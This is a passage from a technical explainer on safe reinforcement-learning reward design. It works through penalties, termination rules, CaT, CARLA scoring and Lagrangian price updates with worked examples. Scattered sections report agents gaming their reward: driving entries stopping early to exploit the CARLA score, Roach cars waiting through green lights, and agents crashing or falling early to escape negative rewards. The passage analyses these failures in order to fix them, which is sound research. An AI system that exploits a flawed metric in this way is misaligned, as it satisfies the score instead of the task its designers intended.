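In six Safety Gym tasks, the method kept costs close to the limit and earned more reward than two other safe-learning methods that roughly kept to it. Starting with a limit of 50 and tightening it to 25 over 50 rounds of training helped, because the critic's poor early estimates would otherwise have made the penalties too large. Zhang and Guo don't discuss the negative rewards that Safety Gym gives for moving away from a goal, but a trained robot seldom receives them because it mostly moves towards its goal.

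Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, avoid paying for violations by using a separate rule for each sign. Their safety critic estimates $p$, a discounted probability of failure, and $\lambda$ is an adjustable weight:

$$r' = \begin{cases} (1-\lambda p)\,r & \text{if } r \ge 0 \\ \lambda p\,r & \text{if } r < 0 \end{cases}$$

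With $\lambda = 1$, the rules give

| Estimated risk | Reward of +1 becomes | Reward of −1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |

In both columns, more risk means less reward. But when the estimated risk is 0, a reward of −1 becomes 0, so the agent no longer loses reward for doing the task badly. If each step normally loses 1, safe routes of 20 and 200 steps both return 0. In Mountain Car, where every step has a reward of −1, a car at no risk would have no reason to reach the flag. This method can therefore change the ranking of completely safe policies, which the other methods so far preserve, apart from the effects of an added constant.

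Neither rule is enough to prevent failure, because a risky reward can still exceed a safe one after scaling. A step into an unsafe state therefore receives a fixed reward of $-C$, with $C$ above the bound from Thomas and colleagues. Honari and colleagues prove that every safe action is then better than every unsafe one if failures are deterministic and $\lambda$ satisfies a further inequality. For any $\lambda$ up to 1, this penalty is sufficient by itself, because the two rules only move rewards towards zero. Every reward then stays within the original range, so the bound on $C$ still holds. The proof, like that bound, assumes that $C$ is lost on every step after the failure, so a one-off penalty would have to be far larger.

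The experiments suggest that the rules help the agent learn, even if they add little to the guarantee. Honari and colleagues used seven simulated robot tasks, in which a robot had to run without falling or speeding, move in a circle without leaving a safe region, or turn an egg without crushing it. They compared the full method with six others, one of which used the terminal cost without the two rules. The full method had the best returns and the lowest failure rates in two tasks. In three others it failed much less often with similar returns, and in the last two it had higher returns with close to the lowest failure rate. The researchers also removed the constant bonus for staying upright, so an untrained robot that used a lot of effort without moving forward would have received negative rewards.

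### The CARLA driving score

Factors can also apply to a whole episode. On the public leaderboard for the CARLA driving simulator, a car's score for a route is the percentage of the route it completes times an infraction factor. The percentage is never negative, so an infraction can't raise the score directly. But each infraction reduces the credit for distance already covered, so driving on can lower the score if it leads to another infraction.

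In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the factors multiply. Each collision with a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, each collision with another vehicle by 0.6 and each red light by 0.7. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces the product with

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ counts infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is 1.0 for pedestrians, 0.7 for vehicles and 0.4 for red lights. The first infraction costs about the same under both versions. For example, one collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6 under the old formula and 0.59 under the new one.

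Suppose a car hits another vehicle after every 10% of its route. The table shows its score if it stops just before a given collision or drives to the end.

| Car stops before | Route completed | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collision | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Second collision | 20% | 12 | 11.8 |
| Third collision | 30% | 10.8 | 12.5 |
| Fifth collision | 50% | 6.5 | 13.2 |
| Does not stop | 100% | 1.0 | 13.7 |

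Under the old formula, the car scores highest by stopping after a fifth of the route. Driving on through a collision raises the score only if the car then increases its completed distance by more than two thirds, because $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$. A car that has completed more than 60% of the route can't make up for another collision even by finishing.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, pointed out this incentive and proposed a change to the metric. The routes were long, and each training route had around 100 difficult situations. The highest score in their comparison on the secret test routes was 6.9 out of 100, from a model that completed 18.1% of the distance. Their own model completed 11.8% and scored 5.6. These figures don't show which models stopped on purpose, since a car that gets stuck also leaves its route unfinished. But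 CARLA confirmed that participants had worked out that stopping early was the best approach, and changed the formula in March 2025.

The new formula is the reciprocal of a linear count of infractions, though CARLA describes it as linear. It removes the incentive to stop early only when infractions are spread fairly evenly along the route, though CARLA says that early stopping will no longer work. Under either formula, a car that has driven 90% of its route cleanly and is certain to hit a pedestrian in the last 10% scores 90 if it stops and 50 if it finishes. The new formula also does less to deter repeated violations. The fifth collision with a pedestrian used to halve the score, as the first did, but now reduces it by only a sixth.

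Neither version passes the test that Knox and colleagues applied to published driving rewards. A parked car makes no progress and scores 0, while a car that drives halfway and then crashes into another vehicle scores about 30. When the score is non-negative and the factors are between 0 and 1, no drive can score below 0, so parking can never score higher than driving.

### Training on route completion

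Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, use a similar product as a training reward. On each step, the car earns the percentage of the route it has just completed, times a factor for every soft rule it is breaking, such as the speed limit. A collision or another major infraction ends the episode:

$$r_t = \mathrm{RC}_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

$\mathrm{RC}_t$ is the progress on that step and $p_{i,t}$ is 1 while the car obeys rule $i$. $T$ is 1 if the episode ends in a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise.

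Apart from $T$, the reward is never negative, so the car loses reward by ending the episode early. A car that crashes halfway loses the remaining 50 points plus 1 more. The deterrent weakens as the car approaches its destination, and with 1% left a crash loses it only about 2 points.

Jaeger and colleagues kept $T$ small so that an untrained car would still learn to move. A car that covers 2% of the route and crashes earns about 1 point, more than the 0 it would earn by staying parked. They also kept the soft factors above 0 for any rule that an untrained car can't avoid breaking, such as the rule against jerky driving, because a factor of 0 would cancel all the reward for its progress and leave it nothing to learn from.

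Unlike the leaderboard's score, the reward applies each factor only to progress made during the violation. Earlier progress keeps its full value, so the car has no reason to stop halfway to protect it. The whole route is worth 100 points before penalties, so covering more ground per step doesn't raise the car's total. Suppose doubling its speed doubles its progress per step and incurs a factor of 0.6. Speeding then earns 1.2 times as much on a single step, so the one-step condition fails. Over the whole route, without discounting, the safe car earns 100 and the speeding car earns 60.

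Discounting can reverse this result on a long route. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a safe car that needs 100 steps has a return of about 63, compared with 47 for one that speeds and needs 50. If the safe trip takes 1,000 steps and the fast one 500, speeding has the higher return, 11.9 compared with 10. Rewards from most of the route are then discounted so heavily that they barely affect the return, and the comparison is close to the one-step case again.

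The finite total also prevents the car from collecting reward for waiting. Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with that of Roach, an earlier driving agent trained on a sum of terms for speed, position and direction. Roach's reward function gives a car reward at every step for having the right speed, which is zero at a red light, so some cars learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one.

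The simpler reward was harder to learn from with small batches. In training with batches of 256 samples, cars scored 34 on the leaderboard's metric with Roach's reward and 21 with the new one. With batches of 1,024, they scored 2 with Roach's reward and 38 with the new one. At that size, training with Roach's reward got stuck on policies that didn't drive at all on many routes but still earned reward for position and direction. The new reward didn't have this problem, and larger batches made it practical to train on 300 million samples. The score rose to 64, still short of the 73 achieved by a hand-written planner that knew in advance which situations it would face.

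## Penalties that cut off later reward

A car trained on the reward of Jaeger and colleagues loses 1 point for a collision. The collision also ends the episode, so the car loses everything it would have earned on the rest of its route, which is usually much more. Many violations don't end the episode. A robot can keep walking after briefly overloading a knee motor, and a car can keep driving after running a red light. Designers can impose a similar loss for these violations by withholding some or all of the later reward without ending the episode. This deters the agent only if the reward it expects to lose is positive in total.

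### Stopping the reward at the first violation

In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) consider tasks in which the agent should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its total cost within a limit. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task.) They convert each task into an unconstrained one in which the agent earns the usual reward until its total cost exceeds the limit, then enters an absorbing state and receives a termination reward $r_e$.

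Let $S$ be the return of the best safe policy, and let $U$ be the most that a violating policy can collect before the cut-off. For deterministic tasks of fixed length, Sun and colleagues prove that the best safe policy is also the best policy in the new task if $r_e$ is low enough. The proof comes down to

$$U + r_e < S$$

In the maze used by Sun and colleagues, the agent receives −0.1 per step for up to 32 steps and has to reach a goal without touching lava, which ends the episode. It earns 30 for every step it spends at the goal, so an agent that knows the way can earn several hundred and would lose most of that by touching lava first. An agent that has never found the goal loses 3.2 by wandering safely until time runs out, and less by walking into the lava early, so with $r_e = 0$ it would do better in the lava. They set $r_e$ to −10, well below −3.2, which makes touching the lava worse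 than wandering.

Sun and colleagues' agent solved an easy maze 10 times out of 10 and a hard one 8 times out of 10, while the best of three other algorithms managed 4 and 2. The difference can't be attributed to early termination alone, because they also gave their agent a recurrent network, which carries information over from recent steps, to compensate for how little of the maze an agent sees when it stops at its first mistake. Three simulated walking robots, trained without the usual bonus for staying upright, provide a cleaner comparison. The agents learned to walk only with early termination, whether or not they had the recurrent network.

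Sun and colleagues set the cost limit to zero for most tasks that allowed some cost. They point out that this fails if a band of dangerous ground surrounds the starting point and the original limit allows one crossing, because an agent with zero tolerance never gets out.

### How high the minimum reward must be

The designer can also meet the condition by leaving what the agent gets after a violation at 0 and raising every other reward, rather than lowering what follows a violation. In this second form, which *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) attributes to a 2022 version of the work by Sun and colleagues, the learned policy will be safe if the minimum reward is high enough, and adding a constant can make it so.

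A minimum reward of 0 may not be high enough, because the agent keeps whatever it earned before the cut-off. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reckless gait earns 10 per step for 8 steps before the robot breaks a rule. Its return is about 77. A safe gait that earns 0.5 per step forever has a return of 50, so the reckless gait has the higher return even though it forfeits all later reward.

The bound from Thomas and colleagues shows how much is enough. Setting their penalty after the violation to 0 gives

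$$r_{\min} > (r_{\max} - r_{\min})\left(\frac{1}{\gamma^{H}} - 1\right)$$

where $H$ is the longest time between the point of no return and the violation. If the rewards span a range of 1, the lowest has to exceed 0.11 when $H$ is 10 and 1.73 when $H$ is 100.

Lowering $r_e$ by 10 makes every violation 10 points worse, apart from discounting. Adding 10 to every reward instead makes a violation 10 points worse for each remaining step, so it deters early violations far more than late ones.

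### Losing a share of the future

Chane-Sane and colleagues wanted a four-legged robot, Solo-12, to walk while staying within more than 60 limits on things like torque, joint speed and posture. They argue that cutting off all future reward at any violation is too harsh, because a robot that is over a limit then gets no signal about how to recover. Their method, Constraints as Terminations (CaT), removes a larger share of future reward for larger violations.

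On each step, the program measures $c_i^+$, the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, which is 0 if the robot is within the limit. It divides this by $c_i^{\max}$, a running average of the largest excess in recent training data, and caps the result at 1. It then multiplies by $p_i^{\max}$, the most that this limit can take away. The largest result over all the limits is the termination probability:

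$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max} \min\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 1\right)$$

For hard limits, such as the one on knee collisions, $p_i^{\max}$ is 1. For soft limits, such as the one on torque, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so the robot can explore first.

The method treats $\delta$ as the probability that the robot loses all reward from this step onwards. There is no need to draw random numbers, because the program can weight each reward by the probability that the robot still receives it. That probability is the survival product, and the robot maximises the expected value of

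$$\sum_t \gamma^t \left[\prod_{k=0}^{t} (1-\delta_k)\right] r_t$$

Once the program has computed $\delta$, two lines of code change in a standard algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization). The first multiplies each reward by $1-\delta$. (A sentence in the paper gives the factor as $\delta$, but the pseudocode has it right.) The second puts $\delta$ in place of the flag that marks the end of an episode. This flag is the $d$ in the Q-learning target, and it is normally 0 or 1. With a fraction in its place, the return that the algorithm learns to predict becomes

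$$(1-\delta)\,r + \gamma\,(1-\delta)\,V(s') = (1-\delta)\,\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

where $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state. The simulated robot carries on from wherever it is.

The second line makes CaT much stronger than just multiplying each step's reward by a factor. The table compares the two for a robot that earns 1 per step forever, with $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Behaviour | Factor of 0.75 on the step's reward | CaT with $\delta = 0.25$ |
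|---|---|---|
| Never violate | 100 | 100 |
| Violate once, now | 99.75 | 75 |
| Violate on every step | 75 | 2.9 |

If a violation brings an immediate gain $g$ and the safe return from this step onwards is $V$, CaT deters it if

$$V > \frac{(1-\delta)\,g}{\delta}$$

This is the earlier condition for a multiplicative penalty, with the whole remaining return in place of one step's reward. At $\delta = 0.25$, the remaining return has to be more than three times the gain to deter a violation. A robot with a remaining return of 100 won't violate for a gain of less than 33, but one with a remaining return of only 10 will violate for any gain above 3.3.

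Because $\delta$ is a maximum, a robot that is already far over one limit can exceed others by a smaller relative amount without losing any more reward. The scaling can also leave a limit with almost no effect. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) found this in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, with a simulated spacecraft that grabs tumbling debris. The spacecraft should hold almost still while it grips, so its speed limit is 0.01 metres a second. But it has to approach at about 0.1, so the largest recent excess, which sets the scale, is about 0.09. Drifting 0.01 over the limit during the grip is only a ninth of that, and $\delta$ is about 0.03. They fixed this by splitting the limit in two. A limit of 0.08 always applies, and a limit of 0.01 with its own scale applies only during contact, which raises $\delta$ for the same drift to about 0.5.

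### What CaT achieved

Chane-Sane and colleagues compared four methods in simulation, training each four times on flat ground. One of these, N-P3O, is their reproduction of a competing method that learns separate estimates of cost.

| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT with every limit hard | 0 | not applicable |
| Early termination at any violation | 0 | not applicable |

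The early-termination row is a version of CaT in which any violation sets $\delta$ to 1. It imitates the rule of Sun and colleagues but not their whole algorithm, and their walking robots had one constraint instead of 60, so its results don't contradict theirs.

Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that early termination failed because an untrained robot always violates some limit, which is plausible. If the robot had an independent 95% chance of respecting each of 60 limits, it would respect them all on fewer than 5% of steps. Nearly every reward would then be 0, so the rewards would rarely distinguish better attempts from worse ones. A zero gate causes the same failure to learn when success is rare.

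Soft limits also worked on the real Solo-12. Over an obstacle course with stairs, a slope and a high platform, the robot succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. It managed the stairs sideways in only 42.5% of attempts, often failing because it did not try to climb them. In a second version, Chane-Sane and colleagues replaced the reward for following the commanded speed with a limit on the speed error. Success on the sideways stairs rose to 85%, but the robot exceeded the torque limit more often on every obstacle.

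### A future worth −100

All of this assumes that rewards are never negative. If the robot earns −1 per step, its safe return is −100. One violation with $\delta = 0.25$ multiplies that by 0.75, which gives −75, so the robot gains 25 by breaking the rule. Violating on every step gives −2.9, and a single violation of a hard limit gives 0, so the method's strongest penalty produces the largest gain.

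Chane-Sane and colleagues state the assumption and add that it loses no generality as long as rewards have a lower bound, presumably because a designer can always add a constant. In an endless or fixed-length task, adding a constant doesn't change which of two safe policies is better, but it does change how safe policies compare with violating ones. Suppose the safe robot earns −1 per step and a single violation with $\delta = 0.25$ brings an immediate gain of 10.

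| Constant added to each reward | Return if safe | Return after one violation | Gains that CaT deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −67.5 | none |
| 1 | 0 | 7.5 | none |
| 2 | 100 | 82.5 | up to 33 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 757.5 | up to 333 |

With a constant of 1, no reward in this example is negative and the assumption holds, but the violation still pays. It stops paying once the constant exceeds 1.3. Beyond that, the constant keeps making violations more expensive. In general, adding $b$ to every reward takes a further

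$$\frac{\delta\, b}{1-\gamma}$$

from a robot that violates once, which is 25 points for each unit of $b$ in this example. That is a subtracted penalty under another name. Two designers who start from the same task and the same limits, but place zero differently, will train robots that take different risks.

The claim is therefore true only in the sense that a designer can always meet the assumption. The size of the constant still affects safety, and too large a value has its own drawback. With a constant of 11, a robot that stands still without breaking any limit earns nearly the full 1,000, and any attempt to walk that risks a violation also risks losing a quarter of that reward.

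### Energy penalties that shrink during a violation

Subtracting penalties for power use and jerky motion can make a walking robot's reward negative. In *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2025) noticed that negative rewards conflict with CaT, so they changed the form of their power penalty. In a later paper on the same kind of lunar robot, they analyze the problem and extend the change to every reward term.

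Let $r^+$ be the positive part of the reward, $\psi$ the power used and $\lambda$ the price of power. During a violation, CaT turns the reward into

$$(1-\delta)(r^+ - \lambda\psi) = (1-\delta)\,r^+ - (1-\delta)\,\lambda\psi$$

The factor reduces the power penalty by the same proportion as the rest of the reward, which weakens the deterrent even when the total is positive. Suppose $r^+$ is 5 and the power penalty is 2. A violation with $\delta = 0.25$ reduces the positive part by 1.25 but also reduces the penalty by 0.5, so the robot loses only 0.75 on that step. If the penalty were 5, the robot would lose nothing, and above 5 it would gain.

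Breaking a limit also reduces the power penalty at the worst moment, because the motions that break the limits tend to use the most power. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that the robot then benefits twice, from whatever the violation achieves and from the smaller power penalty. When the robot breaks a hard limit, the power penalty falls to zero.

Under their rule that every term must be a bounded, non-negative reward, the penalty for leg power becomes $0.5\,e^{-\psi/450}$, with power in watts. This can be rewritten as

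$$0.5\,e^{-\psi/450} = 0.5 - 0.5\left(1 - e^{-\psi/450}\right)$$

which is a constant bonus of 0.5 minus a penalty that can never exceed 0.5. So the rule amounts to adding a constant, with the advantage that the designer knows how large it must be. The terms for power and smoothness add up to at most 1.15 per second, compared with at most 5 for reaching the target pose. They also give an untrained robot, which earns almost nothing for its pose, something to lose.

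With the bounded form, the first 450 watts reduce the robot's reward by 0.32 and the next 450 by only 0.12, so the incentive to save power weakens as power use rises. Even under the rule, the factor further weakens this incentive during a violation. A robot over a soft limit with $\delta = 0.25$ gains only three quarters of the usual amount by saving power. The rule does ensure that, for any given motion, a larger $\delta$ can never raise the return.

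The experiments don't isolate the effect of this change. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained four policies with positive rewards: one with all the limits, one with only the hard limits, and two that each left out a single soft limit. Removing the soft limits raised the share of time over the knee-torque limit from 0.006% to 13.92%, which shows that the limits matter but doesn't test the form of the penalties. A comparison with the 2025 robot doesn't isolate the effect either, because the terrain, the limits and other reward terms also changed. A direct test would train two policies under the same limits, one with subtracted penalties and one with positive rewards. Until someone runs that test, only the algebra supports the rule. The algebra is sound, but the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

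### Gates that stay shut

Some methods act as a permanent gate, replacing all later rewards with a fixed floor after a violation. Sauté RL, introduced by Sootla and colleagues in 2022, does this for tasks with a cost limit. The agent observes how much of its cost allowance remains. It earns the task reward until the allowance runs out, then earns the floor on every later step. The aim is to stay within the limit in every episode, not just on average.

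*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) builds the same kind of gate from rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always stay balanced". A program called a reward monitor checks each state against the rules and assigns the reward. When the agent breaks a safety rule, the monitor gives a fixed reward $\zeta \le 0$ for the rest of the episode, overriding the rewards from all the other rules.

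If the safe agent earns $r$ on every step of an endless task and the violation brings no other gain, the floor only has to be below $r$, as in the one-step case. When the agent can profit for a while before the gate shuts, the bound from Thomas and colleagues applies, because their penalty $C$ on every later step is a floor of $-C$. In their setting, the bound puts the floor below −0.11 for rewards between 0 and 1, and below −1.11 for rewards between −1 and 0.

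A task that ends on success can need a much lower floor, because the violation may shorten the time the agent spends at the floor. Suppose a car receives −1 per step until it arrives. It needs 35 more steps if it waits at a red light and 5 if it runs the light. Without discounting, the return for waiting is −35. With a floor of −2, the return for running the light is −10, although the floor is twice as bad as an ordinary step. The floor has to be below −7 for waiting to have the higher return.

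Adalat and Belardinelli's monitors score how well the agent satisfies each rule, from 0 to 1, and multiply the score by a weight. With positive weights, the rewards are never negative, so a floor of 0 can't reward a violation. But if a monitor gives a reward only when the agent has completed its task, the agent gets 0 until then whether or not it has broken a rule. A slightly negative floor would separate the two cases.

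They also want an agent to be unable to get back to a positive return after an unsafe act, and give the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A floor of 0 doesn't achieve that, because a car that earns 1 per step and runs a light halfway through a 100-step episode keeps the 50 points it already has. Its return doesn't have to be negative to deter it, though, since a car that obeys the rules earns 100.

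If a gate stays shut after a violation, the agent has no more reward to lose, so running a second red light brings no further penalty. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an alternative by Jiang and colleagues (2024) that keeps larger violations worse than smaller ones. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the cost, but only once the total cost passes the limit, and the step that passes it also takes the penalty for all the earlier cost. With a limit of 25 and a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the first 25 units bring no penalty and the next one brings a penalty of about 26. Because the penalty is subtracted, the method also works when rewards are negative, provided the penalty per unit is high enough. The drawback is the sudden jump at the limit, which is hard for a network to estimate.

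### Clipping at zero

Code for legged robots often deals with negative rewards more bluntly. In legged_gym, a widely used library from ETH Zurich, a setting called only_positive_rewards replaces any negative total reward for a step with 0. According to a comment in the code, this avoids problems with early termination. An untrained robot stumbles and jerks, so its penalties exceed its rewards, and if a fall ends the episode, it does best by falling immediately. Clipping the total at 0 removes this incentive because a robot on its feet can never earn less than the 0 that follows a fall.

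But clipping also removes the part of any penalty that would take the reward below zero. If a step's reward is 1 before a violation, penalties of 3 and 300 both lower it to 0. If the reward is already 0, a violation doesn't change it. An untrained robot may spend most of its time at 0, where it has no incentive to fall but also none to avoid collisions. The library adds a separate termination penalty after clipping, which can take the reward below zero, but its default weight is zero.

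Clipping can also favour bursts of violations. Suppose one gait earns 1 on every step, and another alternates between −8 and 5. Over two steps, the first gait earns 2 in total and the second loses 3. Clipping negative rewards to zero raises the second gait's total to 5 and leaves the first at 2. A robot could therefore learn to concentrate all its violations in one step and collect the full reward on the next.

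Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, avoid the flat region at zero by turning the penalties into a factor. They add up the positive terms and the negative terms separately and combine them as

$$r' = r^+\, e^{\,c\,r^-}$$

where $r^-$ is zero or negative and $c$ is a positive constant. The result is never negative, and a larger penalty always lowers it as long as $r^+$ is above zero. The table shows how much a robot loses on a single step from a violation that adds 3 to its penalties, if the penalties already total 1 and $c$ is 0.5.

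| Positive terms | Plain subtraction | Clipping at zero | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2.36 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the exponential factor still gives the robot some reason to avoid the violation, while clipping gives none. In the bottom row, neither gives any. The exponential factor therefore needs a positive reward term that the robot can earn even early in training, such as partial credit for moving at roughly the commanded speed.

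## Constraints with an adjustable price

With every method so far, the designer must choose a number, such as a penalty, a factor or a floor, whose right value depends on the task reward. Designers can instead set a limit on violations and let the training program find the penalty. The program tracks the task reward and the violations separately. It raises the penalty per violation while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it while the agent is below the limit.

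### Reward and cost kept apart

A constrained Markov decision process is a reinforcement learning task with a cost signal alongside the reward. In the simplest case the cost is 1 on a step with a violation and 0 on any other step. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost. The designer sets a limit $d$, and the agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

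The limit applies to the average over episodes, so a single episode can go far over it if the others stay well under.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that designers should always separate the two signals. A designer has to train an agent to find out which penalty meets a safety requirement, whereas a limit states the requirement directly. A cost can also be reused across tasks. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is assembling, but a reward for assembling one product is little help in teaching it to assemble another. The designer still has to define the cost correctly, and Ray and colleagues suggest learning it from human data where that is hard.

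The usual way to solve the problem is to combine the two signals again, with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation. At any given price the agent trains on $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost of the step, so it faces an ordinary subtracted penalty. After each round of training, the program updates the price:

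$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the price changes. The program subtracts the cost, whereas Zhang and Guo's method multiplies the reward by a cost-based weight. Because the cost is subtracted, a negative task reward can't turn the penalty into a bonus.

### A few updates by hand

The car needs 20 steps to reach its destination but can end the episode at once by crashing. With a reward of −1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, driving returns −18.2 and crashing returns minus the price. If each crash counts as 1, the limit is 0.1 crashes per episode and $\eta = 10$, a round in which the car always crashes raises the price by $10 \times (1 - 0.1) = 9$, and a round without crashes lowers it by 1. We assume the car finds the best policy for the current price in every round.

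| Round | Price | Return for crashing | Return for driving | Car's choice | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −18.2 | crash | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | −9 | −18.2 | crash | 18 |
| 3 | 18 | −18 | −18.2 | crash | 27 |
| 4 | 27 | −27 | −18.2 | drive | 26 |
| 12 | 19 | −19 | −18.2 | drive | 18 |
| 13 | 18 | −18 | −18.2 | crash | 27 |

If the reward is +1 per step, driving returns +18.2 and crashing returns 0. The car drives from the first round, its cost stays below the limit, and the price stays at 0. If the reward is −10 per step, driving returns −182, and the price climbs to 189 before the car stops crashing. The same update finds a suitable price in all three cases without the designer checking the sign or scale of the reward, but in the last case the car crashes for 21 rounds first.

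The sign of the task reward matters here only because a crash ends the episode. If the car drives on after a violation, the adjustable penalty only has to exceed the gain from the violation, as with any other subtracted penalty.

### When the right price leaves a tie

From round 4 onwards, the car drives for nine rounds and crashes in the tenth. It averages 0.1 crashes per episode over those ten rounds, exactly the limit, but no single round has that rate. If the designer stops training after round 13, the trained car always crashes.

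Massiani and colleagues explain why no price would fix this. In their example, an agent in a safe state can stay there and earn 0, or take an unsafe action that earns 1 and leads to failure one step later. The discount factor is 0.1, so a failure one step away counts as 0.1. The limit on discounted failure is 0.01. If the agent takes the unsafe action with probability $\theta$, its return is $\theta$ and its discounted failure is $0.1\,\theta$. The best policy within the limit is therefore $\theta = 0.1$.

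With a price of $\lambda$ on failure, the agent maximises

$$\theta - \lambda \times 0.1\,\theta = (1 - 0.1\,\lambda)\,\theta$$

Below a price of 10, it does best by always taking the unsafe action, and above 10 by never taking it. At exactly 10 the bracket is zero, so every value of $\theta$ gives the same score. The price of 10 is correct in the sense that $\theta = 0.1$ is among the best policies, but so are always failing and never failing. A limit above zero can call for a mixture of safe and unsafe actions, and a single reward makes a mixture optimal only when the actions in it tie. (In practice a policy changes gradually, so it may hover around the right mixture instead of jumping between extremes.)

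A limit of zero avoids the problem because it permits no mixture. The only acceptable policy is $\theta = 0$, and every price above 10 makes it the unique best choice. The price doesn't have to be exact, so a sufficiently large fixed penalty also works. The update is also simpler because cost can't fall below zero, so the price never decreases. It rises until the agent stops violating the limit.

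### RCPO and Safety Gym

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) builds on earlier actor-critic algorithms with an adjustable price, which train a policy alongside an estimate of its return. The paper's method, RCPO, trains that estimate on the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$. It updates the estimate fastest, the policy more slowly and the price slowest, so that the policy has time to adapt to each price before the next one. The paper tests RCPO on six simulated robots with a limit of 25% on average torque. The table compares RCPO with a fixed price of 0.1 on four of these robots.

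| Robot | Reward, fixed price | Torque, fixed price | Reward, RCPO | Torque, RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | −0.4 | 13.9% | 1,547 | 26.7% |
| Ant | 1,012 | 16.6% | 1,032 | 15.2% |
| Humanoid | 1,152 | 28.5% | 606 | 24.3% |
| Walker | 824 | 13.6% | 592 | 25.2% |

The same fixed penalty weight stopped the cheetah from running and was too low to keep the humanoid within its limit. RCPO ended near or below the limit on every robot, though the walker did better with the fixed weight. Tessler and colleagues note that a robot that collects more reward needs a higher weight. Because returns grow during training, a weight that suits a trained robot may be too high for one early in training.

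They also trained a rover in a grid world with a reward of −0.01 per step, where hitting a rock ended the episode. To save time, they started the price at 0.6 instead of 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, crashing can avoid at most 1 in discounted step penalties, so the starting price already offset most of the possible benefit.

In an ICLR Blogposts reproduction of the cheetah experiment with PPO, the price had to rise much further to have an effect, so it needed a higher learning rate than the policy. This violates an assumption of RCPO's convergence proof, but the robot still learned to walk within its limit.

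OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common test for such methods, with 18 constrained tasks in which a simulated robot must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 units of cost per 1,000-step episode. They scaled the results so that unconstrained PPO scored 1 for both return and cost above the limit. PPO with an adjustable price, known as PPO-Lagrangian, stayed close to the limit, with an excess cost of 0.026, but its return was only 0.24. A rival method, which recalculates its penalty at every update, had a return of 0.78 but an excess cost of 0.59.

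### A price that arrives late

The program can raise the price only after it has measured violations. Ray and colleagues note that agents of the kind they tested, which don't store past experience, must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them. A common implementation slows the first response further by adjusting the price with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update, so the first step is the same size whether the agent is slightly or far over the limit. Starting with a high price would prevent some early violations, but it can teach an untrained agent to do nothing.

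The price also comes down late. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, trace the oscillation to the form of the update. Apart from the floor at zero, the price equals its starting value plus $\eta$ times the sum of all past excesses, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is falling fast. Once the agent is safe, the price stays high until enough rounds below the limit have cancelled the earlier excess.

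PID Lagrangian, a 2020 method by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, adds two terms to the price, one for the current excess over the limit and one for the trend in that excess. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost drops from 60 to 40. The ordinary update still raises the price, but the term for the current excess shrinks as the excess falls from 35 to 15, which can lower the price overall. The method has more settings to tune, and *LOCU* (2026) found that only a narrow range of them was reasonably stable in a task with several constraints.

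Zhang and colleagues add a running estimate of the disturbances that affect the cost, and they start the limit at the agent's current cost and tighten it gradually. On standard benchmarks, these changes reduced the violation rate by up to 74% and average cost by up to 67%. The gradual limit allows early violations by design, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real robot.

Other methods start charging before the agent reaches the limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a barrier, a penalty that grows steeply as the expected cost approaches the limit. If the cost is $x$ below the limit, the barrier acts like a price of

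$$\frac{1}{\tau x}$$

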